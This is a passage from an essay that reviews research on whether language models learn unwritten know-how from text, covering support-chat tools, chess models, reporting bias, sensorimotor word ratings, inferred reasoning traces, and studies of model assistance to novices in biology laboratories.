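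For pretraining, the study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline figures suggest. Texts together with verdicts contain more information about what people value than an extensive list of criteria does. Measuring how much of this a model can recover from texts alone would require comparing a model trained with the verdicts to one trained without them. Even the full model can only rank stories roughly as readers would, which takes less skill than writing a story.

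### Support agents who learned from other agents' chats

Some workplaces already use tools trained on skilled workers' records. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied one such tool using data on 5,172 customer-support agents. During chats with customers, the tool suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on earlier support chats, along with data on how those chats turned out and which agents performed best. The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

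Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and the quality of their work improved, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In the earlier working paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) estimated the average gain at 14 per cent and the gain for novices at 34 per cent.

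One would expect this pattern if the tool passed the best agents' know-how to everyone else. Novices lacked that know-how and so had much to gain, while the best agents received suggestions based on what people like them already did. The slight fall in the quality of the best agents' work might mean that they sometimes accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves.

The researchers became more cautious about calling this know-how tacit. The first abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Generative AI at Work* (2023), offered suggestive evidence that the tool spreads "the potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers". A later working paper abstract replaced this phrase with "best practices", and the published abstract uses neither phrase. The caution seems right, because nobody asked the best agents to write down everything they knew and then tested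 how novices performed using what they wrote. Without that comparison, the study cannot show that the chats contained more than the agents could have said.

Novices might also have gained for simpler reasons. The tool saved typing and linked to the company's technical documents, which describe the work rather than record it. It also improved the agents' English, particularly among those working outside the United States. But some evidence points to learning. When the tool broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The wording of weaker agents' messages also became more like that of stronger agents. The agents had learned something, apparently from the suggestions, but it could as easily have been useful phrases as a sense of when to use them.

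Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the tool helped most with moderately rare problems. An agent might meet such a problem only once or twice a year and never get good at it, but an archive from thousands of agents contains enough cases to learn from. Even the archive has too few cases of very rare problems. A collection of records can hold more than any one expert could say simply because no one expert has had all the experience it records.

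### Chess games as a complete record

A chess score, the written list of moves in a game, records everything that happened on the board, whereas a support chat omits what the agent looked up on another screen. Someone who reads "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" knows where every piece stands after those three moves, and can work out every later position in the same way. The score is an extreme case because it is a complete record of play that does not explain what the players knew. It contains no maxims, comments or reasons for any move.

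Language models can learn to play chess from written records of games. Their skill matters here for its source rather than its level, since other computer programs had beaten the best human players long before. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained small language models on millions of games from the website Lichess. He trained each model only to predict the next character in a game's written moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The best model made legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time and played roughly as well as a modest club player. Karvonen could also use the numbers inside the model to work out which piece stood on nearly every square.

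Karvonen's model was trained without maxims and could not have explained its moves, but it played a reasonable game. This is almost the reverse of Ryle's chess player, who could recite every maxim and still played badly. In this case the record contained the know-how, and a learner could extract it and act on it. The model did not need hands or eyes, because it could make a move by writing a few more characters.

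The model also picked up how skilled the players were, which they had not written down, because knowing how good a player is helps to predict the next move. Karvonen could distinguish strong players from weak ones fairly well using the model's internal numbers. When a game began with random moves, the model played worse, presumably because the opening looked like a bad player's and the model went on to predict bad moves. When Karvonen raised its internal estimate of the players' skill, it won more than twice as often in some tests, so it had learned more than its poor play showed.

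In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model only on games between players rated 1,000 or below, which is a beginner's level, and it reached a rating of about 1,500. It did so only when it always played the move it rated most probable. When it instead chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, it made beginners' mistakes about as often as beginners do.

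A made-up position shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 beginners face it, and 400 find the right move, 250 leave the queen undefended, 200 push a pawn, and the rest play various other moves. Only 40 per cent of the beginners get it right, but the right move is still the most common, so a program that always plays the most common move gets it right every time. The games contain better chess than any of the people who played them could have produced, let alone explained.

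This depends on people making different mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on games between players rated up to 1,500, it did not clearly surpass them, and they suggest that those games were less varied. If 600 of the 1,000 beginners make the same blunder, it will be the most common move, and the program will play it too.

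## What writers leave out and whether a model can recover it

Most texts are less complete than a chess score, which records every move. Writers skip what every reader already knows, and they usually cut the false starts that led to the finished page. A farmer who writes to his brother about sheep he has bought does not mention that they have four legs, and a mathematician who publishes a proof seldom mentions the approaches that failed first. A model trained on the letter and the proof has to learn the missing information from other texts in the corpus or infer it.

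### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the tendency of writers to mention what is notable and omit what everyone takes for granted. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) showed this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* with word counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They mentioned somebody's head more than a thousand times as often as somebody's gallbladder, although nearly everyone has both.

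For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official American figures for 2006. The last column divides their mentions by their crashes:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because people also write about crashes in other years and countries, and in novels. Even so, someone who judged by mentions alone would think plane crashes were more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes, but they were over a thousand times rarer.

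Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The second is that people write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire will mention the homes it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed, however many there were.

Writers' omissions caused trouble for programs that gathered common sense by counting statements. One of them, Knext, extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its database from that period was.

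### Black sheep and white sheep

People mention that a sheep is black, but they usually call a white one just a sheep. Suppose they write about 10,000 sheep, of which 9,600 are white and 400 are black, and they mention the colour of half the black ones and one in 200 of the white ones. The corpus would contain 200 mentions of black sheep and 48 of white sheep, and a program that counted these mentions would estimate that 81 per cent of sheep are black, when the true figure is 4 per cent.

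A program that knew how often writers mention each colour could undo the bias:

black sheep = 200 ÷ 1/2 = 400

white sheep = 48 ÷ 1/200 = 9,600

But the counts do not show how often writers mention each colour. They would fit just as well if about 8,100 of the sheep were black and writers mentioned a sheep's colour about one time in 40, whatever the colour. The program needs other evidence to choose between these explanations.

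Ordinary writing contains many clues to what writers leave unsaid, and Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually do. Somebody who writes that a tree had no branches implies that trees normally have them. Similarly, a shepherd who mentions "the only black one in the flock" reveals what colour the others were likely to be. A program that collects explicit statements of fact gets little from these sentences. They are more useful to a language model, because the writer's expectations help it predict words such as "but it didn't break".

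Early language models did badly on colour. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that their answers about the colours of objects matched the biased text more closely than they matched human perception. The models struggled most with objects that have one typical colour, for which they exaggerated the text's bias by about 5 per cent on average. The paper also argues that nobody could remove reporting bias from a corpus as large as these models need.

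The next year, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) returned to the question with two far larger models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They were much better than the small models at giving an object's typical colour, and came closer to human judgments. Both had learned from text without images, so scale alone was enough to overcome much of this bias.

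Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to biases caused by which words tend to occur near one another. Colour is also an easy case because anyone can put it into words, and the billions of pages on the web include picture books and encyclopedias that say what colour sheep are. A large model may have learned to give more weight to those few plain statements than to the many mentions of black sheep. That is an improvement, but it does not show what happens when hardly anyone has written the fact down.

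### How things feel and what the body does

People seldom describe how much of an experience comes through the hands or the torso, which makes bodily experience a harder test than colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 English words. Several thousand people had already rated the words for two psychological databases, on 18 features:

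- Seven features did not refer to any particular sense or movement. They included how pleasant a word is, how exciting, and how easy to picture.
- Six concerned the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it.
- Five concerned action with a part of the body, such as the foot or the mouth.

The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, and measured how closely each model's ranking of the words matched the average human ranking. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, covered only the two OpenAI models. It reported a median correlation with people of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on features without a direct link to the body, and 0.35 and 0.57 on features related to the senses and movement.

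People also disagree with one another, so the researchers in the published study tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-bodily features, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. The six such results for the senses and movement all came from GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, which would be another case of reporting bias. Or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body, as might be true of the knowledge Collins calls somatic. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because either one would lead a model trained on text to do worst on movement.

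Training on images seemed to help. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly on images but GPT-3.5 only on text. In the earlier version of the paper, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings of how far something is experienced by sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, while for the foot and leg it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Across the 18 features, how strongly a feature was connected with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26 per cent of the variation in the improvement over PaLM of Gemini, which had also learned from images. The developers had changed much besides the images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the images' effect.

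Qiu (2025), by contrast, argues that structured, human-like concepts can emerge purely from predicting language, and reports that models' representations match both human judgments and patterns of brain activity. This finding is compatible with the evidence that language alone is limited. A model could place "pasta" close to "noodles" and far from "roses", as people do, and still give poor estimates of how much eating pasta involves the hands.

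### Knowing the answer and knowing how to give it

A model might have learned a lot about bodily experience from its training and still give bad ratings, perhaps because it has not learned how people use the scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words. They then compared which of 1,572 test words the model treated as similar with which ones people did, and found that the correlation had risen from 0.19 to 0.72.

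The ratings used in the further training presumably taught the model how people use the scale. They could not have taught it much about individual test words such as "shouter", which the improved model correctly rated high for hearing and for action with the mouth. The model must already have connected shouting with mouths. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised facts about particular English words.

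Wu and colleagues instead describe the change as a reorganisation of the model's representations. They found almost no relation between which words the model rated well before the training and which it rated well afterwards. That fits their description, but it would also be unsurprising if the original model used the scale so badly that its successes were partly luck.

The improvement depended heavily on the form of the training. A version trained on questions and answers about the senses did no better than the original model on five of the 11 features. The original model, GPT-4o-mini, can process images, but its visual ratings had a slightly negative correlation with human ones, so adding images does not guarantee good ratings either.

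Newer and larger models need less help. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. In one test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better. Many recent models also learn from images, so these results cannot be attributed to text alone.

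But the agreement was much weaker when Chlapanis and colleagues let the models answer freely. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations associated with each. For "art", a person may think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and association with other words. They then compared how often models and people gave each kind of answer for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, against about 0.97 between groups of people. In a second experiment, which used different words and sorted the answers differently, the best result was 0.33 against 0.91.

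The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did not reliably do better. Another model sorted most of the answers, but the results hardly changed when the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand.

Some of the gap may come from how the models and people were compared. The people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models saw English translations. Developers also train chatbots to give helpful, impersonal answers, so a chatbot's answer about "justice" is more likely to mention courts than a memory of a brother who got the bigger slice. A base model might have written more about personal memories like this.

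Better ratings show that a model has recovered more of what people leave unsaid, but not that it will use this knowledge without being asked, as a tutor must when a pupil sounds discouraged. Even perfect ratings would not amount to a bodily skill, since a person can know exactly how much cooking involves the hands and still chop an onion badly.

### Finding the missing steps in other documents

Writers also omit the work that produced the text. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, use a small example. Two consecutive square numbers differ by 35, and the reader has to find the larger one. A web page might print only the answer, 324. Somebody worked it out, perhaps by calling the squares n² and (n + 1)²:

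(n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1 = 35, so n = 17 and (n + 1)² = 18² = 324

Text that gives only "324" contains none of this. But a model's training text may include the same method on another page, such as an algebra lesson or a forum post helping a student. By tracing an answer back to the training text, researchers can study whether models combine documents in this way or only look for the answer.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced each answer given by two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 questions that required simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line.

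The most direct way to measure a document's influence would be to retrain the model without it and see how the probability of the answer changed. Doing that 5 million times is infeasible, so the researchers used an approximation that estimates, from the trained model, how its parameters would shift if one document had counted for slightly more in training. A score of 1 means that the document raises the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. As a check, they removed the most influential documents from the data for a smaller round of training, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

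For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the questions put to the smaller model and 30 per cent of those put to the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, it appeared there 7.4 per cent of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. The answers to some of the individual steps were elsewhere among the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

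The documents that did influence the reasoning often demonstrated the method. For a line through two points, the slope is

(y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Documents that gave this formula, in mathematical notation or code, appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers, whereas documents that helped with one factual question were generally no use for another. The researchers mostly did not find this shared influence for questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

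This is good evidence that a model can learn a method from some documents and apply it where another document would have left it out. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the models' training data, so the most useful ones may have been missing. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the documents they found were so clearly relevant, but they cannot rule it out. They also did not examine the models' later training, and they tested only easy mathematics.

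The study's use of mathematics matters most for the question about know-how. The formula for a slope is technical knowledge in Oakeshott's sense, and thousands of people have written it down. Some of the influential documents were records of practice, such as arithmetic worked with other numbers, but the steps are written out in these too. The study therefore shows that a model can use one text to fill a gap in another, but it provides no evidence about steps that nobody has written out.

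### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Ruan and colleagues tried to supply missing steps directly. They treat a written text as the compressed result of a longer process of thinking, most of which the writer never put down. A person who reads a research paper tries to undo the compression by asking why a claim follows and what the author must have had in mind. The researchers wanted a model to learn in a similar way, and proceeded as follows:

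1. They took web pages about mathematics and cut each into passages of about eight sentences.
2. They gave GPT-4o-mini each passage with the text that came before it, and asked it to write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind the passage.
3. They trained a small model, TinyLlama, on the passages together with these inferred thoughts. Sometimes the thought came before its passage, so that the model learned to think first and then write. Sometimes it came after, so that the model learned to infer a thought from a text.
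4. When they tested TinyLlama on new problems, they let it write a thought before its answer.

For comparison, they trained other copies of TinyLlama for just as long on different material. MATH is a set of secondary-school competition problems, and GSM8K is a set of easier word problems.

| Training material | Correct on MATH | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
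| 8 billion tokens of web text, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

So inferred thoughts improved the model more than nearly 17 times as much original text did. This is partly because GPT-4o-mini already had far more mathematical knowledge than TinyLlama, and its thoughts contained some of it. The paraphrases with added reasoning had the same advantage, and they account for about 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH. The other six seem to come from keeping each thought separate from the passage it explains. When the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, the score dropped to 22.4 per cent.

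To rely less on the stronger model, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama write most of the thoughts itself. It first trained on a smaller set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then proposed four thoughts for each passage in a new set of pages. The researchers gave each proposal a weight and picked one at random in proportion to the weights:

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

X is the passage and Z is a proposed thought. The first factor, p(Z), is the probability the model assigns to the thought without the passage. The second is the probability of the passage given the thought. The divisor, q(Z | X), is the probability that the model proposes the thought when given the passage. Dividing by it keeps a thought from being chosen merely because the model proposes it often. The researchers trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts, used that copy to write new ones, and repeated the cycle. MATH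 scores rose for three rounds and stayed well above those of copies trained on the same pages without thoughts.

This improvement is more interesting than the gain from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, because no stronger model supplied the mathematics after the start. It suggests that a model can learn more from a text by trying to infer the reasoning behind it. But the model was small, and the missing steps in mathematics follow largely from logic. Ruan and colleagues have not shown that the method works for letters or negotiations, where a writer's reasons may depend on things no reader could deduce.

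### Whether the inferred thoughts are the author's

The weights don't depend on what the author actually thought. In the example of the two squares, the author might have used algebra or listed the squares in order until two differed by 35. Either thought leads to 324, so p(X | Z) is high for both. The choice then depends mostly on p(Z), how likely the model itself is to produce each thought. Ruan and colleagues say that GPT-4o-mini's thoughts are a stand-in for human ones, and they did not compare them with records of how anybody wrote the pages.

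A model that reconstructs the steps a writer left out may not need to match the writer's own steps to solve problems. A student who reads a proof also reconstructs the steps in her own way, and that is fine if she can then prove something new. The scores on MATH are evidence that the model's reconstructed steps were useful, whether or not they matched the writers' own.

The source of a reconstruction matters more when the question is what the corpus contains. A useful reconstruction may come mainly from the reader's prior knowledge, as with Oakeshott's cookery book, although a model gets much of its prior knowledge from other texts.

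Reconstructed thoughts also tend to be too tidy. Ruan and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini's were consistent and clean, whereas people try things that fail. A number theorist who tests 40 cases, spots a pattern, and loses a week to a false lemma learns when to abandon an approach, but a smooth derivation leaves that out. Niels Henrik Abel is said to have compared Carl Friedrich Gauss to a fox that wipes out its tracks with its tail. A model could produce an excellent derivation of one of Gauss's theorems, and we might still learn little from it about how Gauss found the theorem.

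Reasons for choices are even harder to recover. A chemist may have heated a mixture to 60 degrees because the reaction needed it, or because the only free water bath was already at 60. If the paper gives only the temperature, a model asked to infer the reason will probably give a chemical one. Researchers could test such inferences where a record of the process survives, for example by hiding a mathematician's drafts or a programmer's revision history from the model and comparing its guesses with what the person did.

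### When different practices leave the same text

No improvement in learning would help if two ways of working always produced exactly the same texts. Call them practice A and practice B. By Bayes's rule, a reader who starts with some odds between them should update those odds as follows:

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = P(A) / P(B) × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

If every possible text is equally likely under both practices, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so no amount of reading changes the reader's odds. The same is true of a model, and whichever practice it favors reflects its prior biases rather than the evidence.

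Two explanations, A and B, rarely predict exactly the same text, though, and a large corpus can reveal very small differences between them. If each document is 1 per cent more likely under A than under B, then 1,000 documents multiply the odds in favour of A by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A thousand transcripts of a tutor's lessons may rule out most of the theories of how she teaches that would fit a single reply. In practice a model may still miss such a small difference, because learning it would barely improve the model's prediction of each document.

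Variety can help more than volume. Someone who solved the problem of the two squares might have factorised the difference:

a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) = 1 × 35, so a = 18 and a² = 324

Suppose two people look for consecutive squares that differ by 35. One solves 2n + 1 = 35, and the other factorises a² − b² as (a − b)(a + b). If only their answers are printed, a reader can't tell the two methods apart, even after a thousand more problems about consecutive squares. But if the next problem drops the word "consecutive", the person who factorises can also write 35 as 5 × 7, which gives a = 6 and b = 1, so the squares are 36 and 1. The formula 2n + 1 does not apply to that pair. Methods that give the same answers on familiar problems often give different answers on unfamiliar ones, so a corpus that covers many kinds of problem contains more evidence of how people work.

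A cook who weighs the salt and a cook who tastes the soup might write identical recipes for years. The difference would show in the text only if they used a saltier stock than usual and somebody wrote about the result. Which cook a model learned from doesn't matter if it only has to write recipes, but it could matter a great deal for a machine that has to cook.

Some steps leave no trace in any single document but affect how often mistakes occur. A single legal brief, for example, does not show whether the lawyer looked up the cases it cites. But lawyers who check cite fewer cases that don't exist, so a model trained on ten thousand briefs could learn that their citations are nearly always genuine. The briefs alone would not show whether the lawyers achieve this by looking cases up, employing a clerk, or citing accurately from memory. A model that memorised the well-known cases would predict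 most of the citations correctly, but might make one up when a client asked about an obscure point.

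## Whether knowledge learned from text works at the laboratory bench

A language model that has filled in what writers left out can use that knowledge directly when the task is to write more text. In a biology laboratory, somebody also has to handle the cells and notice when they look unhealthy. Researchers have tested models both on written questions about laboratory work and as advisers to beginners in a real laboratory. By 2025 the best models were outscoring most virologists on the written questions. But in the laboratory that summer, beginners with models completed the main tasks about as rarely as beginners without them.

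### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. To build it, Jasper Götting and colleagues had dozens of virologists write questions about experiments that had gone wrong, often with a picture of the result. They wanted questions that require bench experience and are hard to answer with a web search. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker scores only by selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones.

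Three dozen virologists, each tested on questions matched to their own specialties, averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored about 44 per cent. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists in their own fields. By 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

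The all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap between models and experts. Suppose each question has five statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The expert gets the whole question right with probability

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

A model that judges 90 per cent of the statements correctly gets about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of the questions right. So although the models score higher, experts who score 22 per cent may still judge most of the statements correctly.

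Scores from different dates may not be strictly comparable either. The original test had 322 questions, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model released in November, lists 279 in the full test. The report leaves out the 172 questions that need images and places Beam among the highest-performing models on the other 107.

### What a high score shows about tacit knowledge

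To write a troubleshooting question, a virologist has to notice that a result is odd, decide which details matter, describe them, list possible explanations, and mark the right ones. In doing so, she puts a good deal of her know-how into words. A similar question for cooks might describe a sunken soufflé, mention that somebody opened the oven door, and offer the door as one of five possible causes. A cook at the stove sees only the soufflé and has to remember the door without being prompted.

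The test can therefore include unpublished knowledge, but only if someone can state it. Much of this knowledge is probably what Collins calls relational. High scores are good evidence that models can supply some of it, which is more than one would expect if they had learned only what is in textbooks. The models may have pieced the answers together from theses and old forum posts, or learned them from examples that developers hired specialists to write.

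Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American think tank, go further. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they argue that people can break tacit knowledge in biology down into separate capabilities, and that a model might put guidance on each one into words. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so anything a model manages to state stops being tacit. This definition makes it hard for tacit knowledge to remain a barrier, but it doesn't show that a beginner can act on what the model states.

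Written tests can get closer to what a scientist sees by using raw experimental data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks of this kind. Many existing tests use pictures that scientists selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. With raw data, the model has to notice more for itself. But somebody still chose the data and set a task with an answer, and the model doesn't have to carry out the experiment.

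### A trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test at the bench, which comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant work. After everyone had four hours of training in using models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

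The participants then worked on five tasks in a laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them no instruction beyond safety training. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. The results for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

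| Task | Succeeded with internet and models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Few people had expected such low figures. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected from 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27 per cent would finish the core tasks with models and 12 per cent without. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40 and 30 per cent. Perhaps people who have used a technique for years forget how much a beginner has to learn, which would also help explain why they leave so much out when they write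 about it. But the virologists were a small group, and chance may account for some of the difference.

### Why the result is neither a clear effect nor proof of none

Only nine people finished all the core tasks, four with models and five without. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8 per cent. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

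Hong and colleagues had planned for a much higher success rate. They later estimated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore cannot show that there was no effect.

The researchers also analysed all five tasks together. Their statistical model allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability, and used the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a fall of about a quarter. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent, but they turned to this analysis only because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned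 analysis would.

Participants with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so an advantage at the beginning shows up again at each later step. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner.

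The trial shows that the forecasts were far too high. Forecasters expected 27 per cent of the group with models to finish, or about 21 people, but only four did. However, they also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27/12), and that ratio lies inside both intervals. Models might help a good deal in relative terms while leaving most beginners unable to finish in eight weeks.

### Wrong advice before the handwork began

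If the models had given good advice and the beginners had lacked the manual skill to follow it, that would explain the contrast with the written tests. The first count for one core task seemed to fit this explanation. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials for the task, the researchers recorded 56 as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks. People could make this choice entirely on a computer, before doing any handwork. But many of those recorded as correct had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and some then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people went into the final handwork with the right materials and a suitable method. The success rate at that stage changes accordingly:

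12 / 56 ≈ 21%

12 / 29 ≈ 41%

The second figure may overstate the participants' ability, since the 29 who chose correctly were perhaps the more able ones. Even so, the recount shows that many failures began at the computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. Choosing correctly required carefully checking data that participants already had, so these mistakes are weak evidence that text leaves out tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues, who are from SecureBio and RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better. SecureBio has an interest in showing that tests like its own predict how much models help in practice.

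### Getting the know-how out of the model

Users may also fail to get correct answers that a model can produce. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners written biology problems. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, however, beginners with models scored 28 per cent, about half of what the latest models scored alone, so they might have done better by submitting the model's answers unchanged.

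METR points out that a trial at the bench also measures a model together with people's skill in using it. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a picture might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not detectably better at growing cells. That counts against the idea that beginners just needed to ask more often, though they may have needed to ask better questions.

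Participants also had to judge the models' replies. Joe Torres, who helped to run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An experienced virologist might have caught such an answer, but a beginner often had to try it and wait for the experiment to fail. Oakeshott had a similar complaint about the cookery book, which helps only a reader who already knows what to expect from it. Participants with models seem to have noticed the problem. Between the second week and the eighth, they came to think less of the models' help, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

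### Skill in the hands and eyes

The beginners probably lacked some of what Collins calls somatic knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text.

But beginners picked up more of this skill than the researchers had expected. The researchers had thought growing cells would be hard to learn because laboratories traditionally teach it through direct mentorship. More than half of the internet-only group managed it without a mentor. Collins's laser builders, by contrast, all needed contact with somebody who had a working laser. They had no videos to watch, so the comparison is better evidence for learning from film than for learning from writing.

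Another way to examine the role of the hands is to have a robot do the experiments. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. After six rounds, making a fluorescent protein cost $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier work. So a model's advice can be useful in a real laboratory when a machine does the handling.

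It is harder to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. People chose the problem and set the limits on what the model could do. The largest improvement came when the model gained access to the internet and data analysis tools, but the team improved some of the materials at the same time. Ginkgo's staff had also built a laboratory where the robots could work reliably, which presumably took a lot of practical knowledge.

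### Experiments that could separate the explanations

By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Written tests are much easier to keep up to date, since anyone with access to a new model can run one. The bench trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR recommends a new trial about every six months. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who, after learning the first results, expected 7 per cent of beginners with access to models to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030.

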